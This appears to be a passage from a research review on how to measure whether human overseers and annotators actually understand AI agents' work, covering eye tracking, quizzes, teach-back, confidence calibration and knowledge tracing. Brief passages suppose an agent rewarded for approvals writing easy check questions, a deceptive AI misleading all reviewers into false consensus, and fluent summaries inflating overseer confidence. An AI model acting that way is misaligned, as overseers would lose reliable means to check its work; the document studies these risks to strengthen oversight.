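So far, workload, eye movements and other bodily signals have predicted understanding only weakly. Measures of workload are also ambiguous, because the same load can accompany good understanding or none. White and colleagues had 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. The students could ask Google's Gemini chatbot anything about three of the pieces. After each piece, they answered four questions without AI, with the code still on screen but little time to reread it.

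Students responded to the vibrations 11.2% more slowly overall in the tasks with AI. The slowdown was 12.7% while they were reading and still 6.9% during the quiz, after they had lost access to Gemini. The researchers excluded moments when students were typing, because typing delays pressing the button. But the students' NASA-TLX ratings didn't differ significantly between the two conditions, and their quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

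A system that interpreted the slower responses as confusion would have predicted lower quiz scores with AI, and one that interpreted them as engagement would have predicted higher scores. Both would have been wrong, because the scores were equal. However, students got full marks on about half the quizzes, so harder questions might have revealed a difference. White and colleagues also don't report whether the individual students who responded slowly scored differently, which would be a more direct test.

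The researchers think the students had two jobs at once, understanding the code and managing the chatbot. Some checked Gemini's explanations against their own reading of the code, while about a quarter mostly read the explanations instead. The researchers suggest that responses remained slow during the quiz because students who had used AI had a weaker grasp of the code and had to work harder to answer. That is plausible, but it would mean that the two groups differed in understanding despite having the same scores, and that the quiz couldn't detect the difference. They also acknowledge that a high load sometimes reflects engagement that helps people remember.

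For our developer, a low load might mean that she designed the orders table herself, or that she has stopped reading. A high load might mean that she is working out how long the lock will last, or that she is lost. A system would need to know something about the migration's difficulty and what she already knows to tell these apart. Asking her how hard it felt wouldn't be enough, since the students' ratings didn't reflect even the extra load that the vibrations revealed.

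### Where these signals could help

Gaze and brain signals are continuous, so they could show when and where someone runs into difficulty, whereas an approval comes only at the end. They also don't interrupt the person, unlike a questionnaire or a button to press every few seconds. That matters a great deal for a pilot and less for our developer, who can stop to answer a question, though she might well prefer a sensor to being quizzed on each of the twenty changes she reviews in a day.

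The best evidence that such signals can help comes from *GazeCopilot* (2025), a study of 25 developers using an AI coding assistant. The system measured signals such as pupil size and where the developer's eyes rested, and added these measurements to the assistant's prompts. The assistant then rewrote the code that seemed to be causing trouble. Developers understood the code faster and more accurately than with the standard assistant. The system also outperformed a version that assumed they were struggling with everything, so the benefit came at least partly from the individual measurements and not just from simpler code.

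Mistakes do less harm in this use than in deciding whether to trust an approval. If the assistant misreads a developer's gaze and simplifies a line she already understood, she loses a little time. But if an agent wrongly concludes that she understands a migration, it may delete data she didn't know the shop needed.

These signals may be most useful for detecting that someone isn't paying attention. If the developer never looked at the command that deletes the delivery region, she can't have learned about the deletion by reading the migration, though she might know about it anyway, perhaps because she asked for it. Not looking at a command is still much stronger evidence that someone doesn't understand it than looking is evidence that they do. Cameras that check whether drivers are watching the road rely on a similar asymmetry.

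How someone reads is also easier to detect than what they understood. The models in *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) distinguished fairly accurately between people reading a passage normally and people searching it for specific information. A developer who only searches the migration for the word "delete" may miss the lock, even if she finds every deletion.

Gaze could therefore help establish how many of the testers who approved the dangerous command in Anthropic's study hadn't read it, which the study left open. An eye tracker could identify at least those who never looked at the command. That takes much less precision than measuring how long the eye rests on each word, so an inexpensive device might be enough. Horikawa and colleagues used a tracker that cost under $200. For a long migration, even an ordinary log of which lines appeared on the developer's screen would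 show that she had approved commands she never saw.

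## Do quizzes and explain-back tests show that an explanation was understood?

A log of what appeared on our developer's screen can show that she never saw a command, but not how she understood the commands she did see. To learn more, the agent could explain the migration and then give her an explanation-uptake test, a short task that shows whether she can use the explanation. Freeze probes test pilots in a simulator in a similar way. Such tests measure understanding more directly than sensors do, though people can pass them without understanding, and some who understand will fail.

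Four kinds are common, and each misses something:

- A factual quiz might ask which column the migration deletes. It reveals missing facts, but the developer can guess, or recognise a phrase from the agent's summary.
- A prediction task might ask what customers will notice if the migration runs at noon. It tests whether she can apply the explanation to a new case, but she might get the answer from general experience with databases.
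- A restatement asks her to explain the migration in her own words. It can expose a misconception that nobody thought to write a question about, but somebody has to judge the answer, and some people understand more than they can put into words.
- An error-finding task gives her code with planted errors. To find them she has to compare what the code does with what it should do, unless she just remembers what it looked like before.

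The choice of test matters because people can do well on one and badly on another. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood AI-written code in only 32.5% of tasks. Even when they understood the description of what the code was supposed to do, they failed to understand the code 58% of the time. Our developer might likewise answer every question about the migration's purpose and still not know what its commands do to the table.

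### Predicting what the system will do

Simulatability is how well people can predict a system's outputs. To test an explanation this way, researchers show it to people and then ask them what the system will do with new inputs.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve contained one decisive stretch, where a peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. A heat map over the curve highlighted this stretch but did not show the rule. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

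When the heat map was fully correct, participants got 69% of the predictions right on average, where guessing would give 50%. But 23 of the 51 people in this group got at least 16 of 20 right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Someone guessing would reach 16 only about 0.6% of the time, so the 23 had almost certainly learned something. Yet only 12 of them could state the rule, while nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to read the heat map without grasping the rule behind it, or they may have been unable to put what they knew into words.

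Stating the rule correctly was better evidence, since 12 of the 14 people who did so also predicted well. But when only 85% of the heat map's highlighted area was in the right place, only eight of the 17 people who named the rule predicted well.

With 70% or 55% in the right place, predictions were barely better than chance. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation was bad rather than that the person failed to follow it. Participants often didn't notice that the explanations were bad. In those two groups, 40% and 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had seen correct explanations.

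The same gap between confidence and performance appears with written explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. They then added GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth count it as an improvement.

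Accuracy depended far more on the follow-up question than on the explanation. When the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", participants predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 82% of the time before seeing any explanation, largely because they assumed it would repeat its first answer. When the follow-up reversed an assumption behind the original question, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it. Almost anyone would therefore seem to understand an explanation if the prediction task were easy.

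Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a similar problem when language models stood in for people. The models had to predict how another model would classify texts. On several datasets, they matched its answers more than 70% of the time after seeing only the task and the class names. The researchers had balanced the texts so that always giving the correct class would score only 50%. The predicting models were apparently solving the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes as the other model, and explanations changed their predictions very little.

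Poché and colleagues recommend testing more often on cases where the system gets the answer wrong. For a database migration, the questions would cover behaviour a sensible developer wouldn't expect, such as a command that looks brief but locks the table. An agent could also give its questions to another model that hasn't seen the migration and discard any the model answers correctly.

### Restating it in one's own words

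Doctors and nurses routinely ask patients to restate explanations, or at least intend to. The review *Teach-back* describes a method in which an educator explains something and the patient explains it back or demonstrates it. The educator then clears up any misunderstanding and checks again, so the method teaches patients as well as testing their understanding.

*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 483 patients leaving an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. The first 239 had an ordinary discharge conversation. The next 244 also had a teach-back conversation with a nurse, which averaged 1 minute 39 seconds. A researcher then asked all the patients about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to come back. Of the patients without teach-back, 49%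 had a gap in at least one topic, compared with 11.9% of those with it. When the researchers phoned two to four days later, the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%.

The first difference probably overstates the benefit of teach-back. Patients in that group had just restated the same four topics and been corrected, so they had rehearsed for the researcher's questions. The study also wasn't randomised, and the researchers knew who had received teach-back. The phone calls are a fairer test. Teach-back patients still did better in them, but by then a third had a gap in their knowledge. If our developer explains the migration correctly on Monday, the agent shouldn't assume that she could still do so on Thursday.

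Other results are mixed. In *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior*, 55% of heart surgery patients who received teach-back fully mastered the material, compared with 40% of those who received routine care. In *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, stroke patients who received teach-back felt a week later that they understood their treatment better, but they knew no more about their new medicines than other patients. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a review of randomised trials, notes that teach-back is often only one part of a larger programme, so its own effect is unclear.

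These studies test whether teach-back helps patients. Mahajan and colleagues didn't test whether a patient's first attempt at restating the explanation predicts what they will get wrong later, which we would need to know to build an estimator.

An AI agent would at least remember to ask its overseers to explain a situation back, a step that clinicians can skip without realizing it. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review of surgical consent, describes a 2019 study in which medical residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time.

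### Finding errors in code

The most direct evidence on programmers comes from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of a third. They didn't know that a test of understanding would follow. The experimenter then put small faults called mutations into all three programs, for example by adding one to a number or reversing a condition, and asked participants to find them.

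| Code | Mutations found | Average time | Wrongly marked as mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% of marks |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% of marks |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% of marks |

Participants found 11% more mutations in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with the chatbot, and took 20% less time. They still did much better on the chatbot-assisted code than people did on unfamiliar code. The loss of understanding mattered little for programs this small, because using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added only 30 seconds to the later search for mutations.

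Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had recognised 59.3% of the mutations they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the chatbot's code. Someone can remember a line well enough to notice a change without knowing why the line was there. Finding mutations also doesn't show whether someone would notice a flaw in the original design, because the original programs had passed the experimenters' tests.

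Participants were partly right about how well they understood the code. Before the search for mutations, 33 of them rated their understanding of each of their two programs. Twelve rated their own code higher, three rated the chatbot's code higher, and 18 rated both the same. Each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per mutation found. But when interviewers asked about AI-written code in general, every participant said they understood it less well than code they write themselves, even though more than half had just rated their two programs equally. The equal ratings may have been right for programs this short, or participants may have known about the problem in general without noticing it in the code in front of them. By the time of the interview they also knew what the study was about, which could have influenced their answers.

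Self-ratings were less informative in Baer and colleagues' experiment. Averaged across the groups, none of the five ratings correlated above 0.24 with prediction accuracy, and the link was clearest among people who had seen correct explanations and already predicted well. The programmers had an advantage because they had tested their code and knew roughly how much of it they had written.

When our developer reviews the agent's migration, she is closer to the participants reading code they hadn't seen before, who missed a third of the mutations. She might do better on a few lines of database commands. But the dangers in a migration lie mostly in what the commands do to the shop, and asking her to find altered lines wouldn't test whether she knows about the tax report.

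### A quiz that blocks the merge

Some developers have already built tests of understanding into code review. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, by IslandBytes, describes a tool for GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code. When a developer proposes a change, the tool sends the altered lines to Claude, which writes three multiple-choice questions about them. GitHub blocks the change from being merged into the shared code until the developer answers all three correctly. Further edits trigger new questions. The developer can retry without limit, and the answer key is hidden in the same comment as the questions, in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse.

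An earlier tool, dkamm's *PR Quiz*, quizzes the reviewer instead of the author. It allows three attempts within ten minutes by default, and skips changes of fewer than 100 lines, so it would skip our migration, which consists of a few commands. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of either tool, so we don't know whether developers who pass understand the changes better than those who never took a quiz.

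A simple calculation shows the most a pass could prove. Suppose each of the three questions has four options, and a developer's chance of answering one correctly doesn't depend on the others. One developer guesses, another has only skimmed the change and gets 60% of such questions right, and a third understands the change and gets 90% right.

| Developer | Passes on the first try | Passes within three tries, with new questions each time |
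|---|---|---|
| Guesses (25% per question) | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Has surface knowledge (60%) | 21.6% | 51.8% |
| Understands (90%) | 72.9% | 98.0% |

The quiz stops nearly all guessers. It is much worse at separating surface knowledge from understanding. If a developer is equally likely to have either, then after a pass on the first try the probability that she understands is

0.729 / (0.729 + 0.216) ≈ 0.77

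Passing the quiz raises the estimated probability that a developer understood from 50% to 77%, but the quiz also blocks 27% of the developers who understood. If developers get three tries, a pass raises the estimate only to 65%. With unlimited tries, everyone eventually passes, so a pass carries no information. Repeating the same questions makes this worse, because a guesser who learns which answers were wrong needs at most four attempts. A system that estimates understanding should therefore record the first attempt, even if the quiz allows more.

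More questions would help. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, a pass raises the estimate to about 85%, and only 7% of those who understand fail. But ten questions take longer, and they add less than calculated here if several of them test the same point.

### Rehearsed answers

A developer can pass many quizzes by repeating the agent's summary or pasting the questions into a chatbot. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) offers design rules that make this harder, drawn from an AI agent that uses Socratic questioning to probe physics students' answers without teaching them. The student must first commit to a prediction, then explain it in everyday words, and then defend it when the agent changes one thing about the situation.

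For the migration, the agent might ask the developer, "Can customers place orders while this runs, yes or no?" It would then ask her to explain why without using database terms. Next, it might ask whether her answer would change if the table had only two hundred rows. Someone who has memorised that "the migration takes a lock" may answer the first question correctly but struggle with the last. Cho calls it a cave when a student abandons a correct answer after such a change to the question. An ordinary quiz would give that student the same score as one who kept the correct answer.

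The agent must also avoid revealing whether an answer was right, since a student who knows will stop reasoning. Cho found this surprisingly difficult. Giving the model a list of banned praise phrases made it praise more, but telling it to make its replies to right and wrong answers indistinguishable worked. The merge gate, by contrast, reports the result after every attempt.

Cho has tested the rules only on simulated students. One student, which pasted in textbook or chatbot answers, scored 4 out of 6 on an early version of the rules. On later versions it scored 0 or 1 in four of six runs and 3 in the other two. Cho wrote both the students' scripts and the scoring rules, and the same family of models played both sides, so real developers may well find ways around the questions. The method also has no way to check who is typing, so a developer who relays every question to a chatbot could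 still pass, although at some point this would take more effort than reading the migration.

### When the system under review writes the questions

If the agent misunderstands its own migration, its questions and answer key will contain the same mistake. It can't ask about the tax report if it doesn't know the report exists. An agent whose training rewarded approvals might also learn to ask easy questions.

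Mahajan and colleagues' study of doctors and patients has the same problem. Doctors told only 63% of patients which symptoms should bring them back to hospital, and the researchers didn't ask patients about topics the doctor had skipped. A patient could therefore leave without knowing when to return and still be counted as having no gap in understanding.

Having a different model write the questions would help with some mistakes, but not if that model sees only the altered lines. A better safeguard is to take the questions from a standing list, like the one the developer needed to answer before approving the migration, and to take the answers from somewhere other than the agent's explanation. A trial run on a copy can show how long the lock lasts, and a database query can count the rows that will change. The administrator could add a question about which reports use the column. Baer and colleagues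 scored predictions against what the simulated AI did, which is why their test exposed the bad explanations. Those explanations would have looked fine if people had been scored on repeating what the heat map showed.

### The cost of interrupting people

If each test took as long as the nurses' teach-back conversations, our developer would spend 33 minutes a day on tests for her twenty changes. She would probably come to resent them and look for the quickest way through them.

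Quizzes take less time if the agent tests only where a misunderstanding would do serious harm. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 36% of developers said they already judge how risky or important a change is before deciding how deeply to review it. A single prediction question about the live database might be worth a minute of the developer's time, even though three questions about a renamed button aren't. That minute isn't all lost, because the agent can use a wrong answer to decide what to explain next.

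### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes experiments on this by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants felt they knew how bicycles and zippers work, but lost confidence when they tried to explain them in detail. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

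In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's sense of understanding an AI's decisions by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and also raised their trust. If explanations make people feel they understand, a test given right afterwards might only measure how fresh the explanation is in their minds.

That is a good argument against asking the developer whether she understood, and against quizzes that reuse the explanation's wording. It is a weaker argument against asking her to explain the migration step by step, since giving such explanations in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments made people realize they understood less than they had thought. But the test has to be hard enough, because a developer who answers three easy questions correctly may become more confident without knowing any more, as the stroke patients did after teach-back.

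## Is an overseer's or annotator's own confidence a usable signal?

The agent could ask our developer how sure she is instead of testing her. Asking takes a few seconds, and an annotation project can collect a confidence rating with every label. In experiments, people are slightly more confident when they are right than when wrong. But the difference is too small to identify most mistakes, and AI help can raise confidence in both right and wrong answers.

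### Asking for a rating

Whether a developer's confidence is a useful signal depends on what the agent asks her. If it asks how sure she is that the migration is safe, she may say 95% because she trusts the agent. If it asks how sure she is that she understands the migration, her answer is about her own understanding, but nobody can easily check it. A more useful question is how sure she is that customers can place orders while the migration runs, because a trial run will show whether she was right.

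Asking people how skilled they are in general is less informative. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes earlier research that selected crowdworkers using their self-assessments, but notes that most people overestimate their abilities.

How useful a confidence rating is also depends on its scale. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and to rate their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. With only two options, anyone less than 50% sure should switch to the other answer. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, instead asked annotators for a lower and an upper bound on how sure an AI's wording sounded. The average range for English phrases was 39% to 61%. Annotators could rate their own confidence in the same way, which would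 show how vague a rating of "about 50%" is.

### Scoring the ratings

To draw a calibration curve, researchers group a person's answers by stated confidence and plot the share of right answers in each group. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

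Suppose an annotator reports 90% confidence on half of her labels and gets 70% of those right, and reports 60% confidence on the other half and gets 60% right. Her expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. ECE doesn't show whether she is overconfident or underconfident. If she had reported 50% instead of 90% on the first half, she would have been underconfident on those labels, with the same ECE.

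Metacognitive sensitivity is whether people are more confident when they are right. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, in this case by comparing people's confidence in their right and wrong answers.

An annotator, like a system that gives the same estimate every time, can be perfectly calibrated but have no sensitivity. Suppose two annotators each choose the better of two answers 100 times, and each is right 70 times. The first reports 70% confidence every time, so her ECE is 0 and her AUROC is 0.5. The second reports 90% confidence on 50 labels, of which 45 are right, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 are right. Her ECE is also 0, but her AUROC is 0.74. If the project can recheck 50 labels from each annotator, it will find about 15 of the first annotator's 30 mistakes, because it has to choose her labels at random. It will find 25 of the second annotator's 30 mistakes by rechecking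 the labels she rated 50%.

### How well confidence separates right from wrong

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 452 people tried to solve 20 logic problems from the entrance exam for US law schools. About half had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem, and the others worked alone. Participants rated their confidence after every answer and estimated their total score at the end. The researchers promised them a bonus for accurate estimates.

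| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Average confidence when right, out of 100 | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence when wrong, out of 100 | 83 | 73 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (AUROC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People who used ChatGPT solved more problems than people who didn't, but both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points. An earlier experiment in the same paper had suggested that AI makes overestimation worse. That experiment compared AI users with people from another team's study, and the difference didn't reappear when the researchers recruited their own control group.

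An AUROC of 0.62 is about as good as the best result for eye movements and text in EyeBench. If a system questioned the answers people were least sure about, and 10% of the correct answers were questioned as a result, it would catch only about 20% of the incorrect ones, under the same bell-curve assumption as for the gaze model.

Fernandes and colleagues calculated AUROC for each person separately and then averaged, so 0.62 measures how well, on average, a person's confidence separates their own right answers from their wrong ones. It doesn't show that a developer who says 90% is more likely to be right than a colleague who says 70%, since the two may use the scale differently. In the ChatGPT group, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well.

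### Recalibrating with known answers

An annotation project can correct for how each annotator uses the confidence scale by mixing in items with known answers. If an annotator reports 90% confidence on 100 of these items and gets 65 right, the project can treat her later ratings of 90% as 65%.

This correction usually doesn't change how her own labels rank by confidence, just as Platt scaling improved the gaze model's calibration but not its AUROC. It can still help when a project compares labels from different annotators. Suppose two annotators label 100 items each and always say 90%, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The AUROC for their combined labels is 0.5 before the correction and 0.70 after it.

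Doing this well takes many items with known answers. An annotator who is right 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 items. For our developer, the known items might be migrations with planted errors, and she would have to review dozens of them for even a rough correction.

People can also learn to calibrate their confidence. In one experiment by Ma, Shi and colleagues, 241 people predicted incomes without AI. Some had to think of reasons why each prediction might be wrong. Others first practised on 20 cases, where they saw the right answers and a chart of their calibration. Both groups were better calibrated than a control group. Betting small sums on each prediction made no significant difference. The control group had the worst calibration, but its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs. Asking people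 whether their confidence is well judged is therefore unlikely to help.

In the next experiment, 117 people made an income prediction, saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, and then made a final decision. About half had practised with feedback first. This feedback group was less likely to make a wrong final decision when the AI was right, but no less likely when the AI was wrong, which is the case that matters most for oversight. One reason may be that they more often chose whichever prediction was more confident, their own or the AI's, which led to mistakes when the AI was confidently wrong. The feedback group had also had more practice, so some of its improvement may come from learning to predict incomes rather than to judge its own confidence.

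### Inferring reliability from agreement

Projects often lack known answers but have several people label each item. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this situation. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together:

1. Guess each item's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each annotator calls a safe item unsafe, or an unsafe one safe.
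3. Recalculate the probability that each item is safe, giving more weight to annotators who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and safe and unsafe items are equally common. If the first says "safe" and the other two say "unsafe", the odds that the item is safe are

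(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so the probability is 80%.

Agreement reveals reliability because accurate people tend to agree with each other. If two annotators are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, whichever label is true, and make their errors independently, they agree with probability

½ + 2(*a* − ½)(*b* − ½)

In the example, the accurate annotator agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, while those two agree with each other only 52% of the time. If we assume that all three do better than chance, we can calculate their accuracies from these agreement rates alone.

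The method needs neither known answers nor stated confidence, but it relies on comparing several reviewers' answers, and our developer usually reviews a migration alone. Even with several reviewers, it would mainly show how reliable she is on average, not whether she understood today's migration.

### Errors that everyone shares

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. That assumption fails when they all read the same misleading AI summary. Suppose three annotators are right on 95% of ordinary items, but one item in five comes with a summary that fools all of them. Their true accuracy is 76%. Each pair still agrees about 92% of the time, which the agreement formula converts to an estimated accuracy of 96%.

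*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) raises a problem for teams that take advice from one flawed or deceptive AI. If the AI misleads everyone in the same way, combining their reports makes the error look like a consensus. Majority voting relies on people's decisions being a reliable guide to the truth, and weighting votes by confidence relies on their confidence being a reliable guide.

Recalibration has a similar weakness. If a project takes its known answers from an earlier majority vote, the answer key will repeat any mistake the voters shared. Even a correct key can't reveal kinds of errors that the known items don't test for.

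### Growing more confident without noticing what is missing

An AI's answer can also mislead people by leaving something out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could request a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had secretly removed one key step. Only 15% of the plans people wrote with this advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of those written without it. People chose whether to take the advice, so those who declined it may have been better planners. How confident people were beforehand made no difference to how often they included the step, but Colombatto and colleagues treat that result with caution because so few plans included it.

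In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received advice. The advice raised recipients' confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. Similarly, our developer could read a summary that doesn't mention the lock, fail to notice the omission and become more confident.

This may happen because people normally notice they are struggling from the effort a task takes, and AI removes that effort. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which instant, fluent answers weaken these signals of difficulty, especially for novices. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that tasks feel shorter with AI because they take less effort. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a similar finding from a 2005 study by Koriat and Bjork, that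 people become overconfident about material that feels fluent.

### Confidence follows the wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People's estimates reached an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore failed to convey much of the available information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

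The researchers then varied the explanations. People were more confident in an answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

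Most participants didn't know enough about the subjects to judge the answers themselves. Our developer may be in the same position with an unfamiliar database feature. Her confidence would then depend partly on the tone and length of the agent's summary, so the agent could raise her confidence just by writing more.

People also respond to confident wording in other languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants saw a difficult geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on replies whose opening expressed certainty 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

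The researchers separately found that GPT-4o was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese when it sounded certain. They multiplied the two rates to get an "overreliance risk" of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. But they never observed anyone relying on a wrong answer, because participants saw no answers. The two rates also come from different sets of questions, and newer models may make fewer errors. The experiment is good evidence that confident wording persuades people in all four languages, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often it misleads them.

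Hedges have different effects in different languages. Participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Terranova and colleagues found that Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain phrases as more confident than English, French or German speakers did. A project that lets annotators describe their own confidence in words may have to calibrate phrases like "fairly sure" separately for each language.

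### Does visible reasoning make people defer?

Many language models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this can lead people to defer to the system too readily, because the visible steps make it look as if it is thinking and so make deference seem natural. People who also believe that AI has superior expertise may then accept its conclusions in place of their own judgement. The steps don't always reflect the process that produced the answer, so they may be a poor reason to trust it.

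Lack and colleagues argue this without an experiment of their own, and they acknowledge that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. Much of the research they cite is about other kinds of explanation in medicine. In one study, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, explanations made lay people more likely to follow AI advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4 also fits part of the argument, since explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

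The paper concludes that asking models to give users reasons for their answers "should be actively discouraged", which goes further than the evidence supports. Seeing the agent's reasoning could also help an overseer, for example by showing that the agent had assumed the orders table was small. To test the argument, researchers could give two groups of developers the same migrations, show the reasoning to only one group, and compare how confident each group was and how many errors it caught.

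### When to use an overseer's confidence

Confidence is most useful on familiar tasks where people regularly find out whether they were right. The programmers in Oertel and colleagues' study had written and tested their code, and those who rated their understanding higher found the faults faster. Our developer may be similarly able to judge how well she understands a kind of migration she has approved many times and watched run.

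An overseer's confidence is least useful when the agent fluently explains something new to her and she never learns that she misunderstood it. Production often provides poor feedback. A risky migration she approved may succeed only because few customers were shopping at the time. If it causes a tax report to fail a month later, nobody may connect the failure with her approval.

The agent could get more useful confidence ratings by asking the overseer for them before it shows its own explanation, as Ma, Shi and colleagues did with people's first predictions. It could also ask her about specific effects that a trial run can check, then show her the results. After a few dozen questions, the agent would have a record of how often she is right when she says she is 90% sure.

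## Can a model predict what a particular person will understand?

With a record of the developer's past answers, the agent could also try to predict, before she opens a migration, whether she will understand it. Tutoring software has long made such predictions about students. They are better than chance, but for real students they are often barely more accurate than assuming the student will get everything right. A model also has much less data to learn from about an overseer than about a student.

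### Updating an estimate after each answer

Knowledge tracing estimates what students know from their past answers and uses the estimate to predict their next ones. The classic version is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. For each skill, it keeps a probability *p* that the student has mastered it. Two rates allow for misleading answers. The slip rate *s* is the chance that someone who has mastered the skill answers wrongly anyway, and the guess rate *g* is the chance that someone who hasn't mastered it answers correctly. After each answer, the new probability of mastery is

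correct answer: *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

wrong answer: *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

Suppose the agent has no idea whether our developer knows which commands lock a table, so *p* is 0.5. The slip rate is 0.1, and the guess rate is 0.25, as for a question with four options. A correct answer raises the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.125) ≈ 0.78, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.375) ≈ 0.12. If her first answer is correct, a second correct answer raises the probability to 0.93, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.32. Wrong answers change the estimate more here because slips are rarer than lucky guesses.

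The full method then adds a learning step, since students may learn from the exercise itself. If a student who lacks the skill has a 10% chance of learning it from each exercise, the estimate rises from 0.78 to 0.80.

The result depends heavily on the two rates, which schools can estimate from many students answering similar questions. If people who don't understand locks could still guess the answer 60% of the time from general experience, a correct answer would raise the probability that someone understands locks only from 0.5 to 0.6.

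### Separating ability from difficulty

In its basic form, Bayesian knowledge tracing treats all questions about a skill as equally hard. Item response theory gives each person an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *d*, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

The number *a* determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer changes with the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. If *a* is 1, a person has a 73% chance of answering correctly when their ability is one point above the difficulty, and a 27% chance when it is one point below. A wrong answer to a hard question therefore lowers the estimate of someone's ability less than a wrong answer to an easy one.

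### Finding the evidence in conversation

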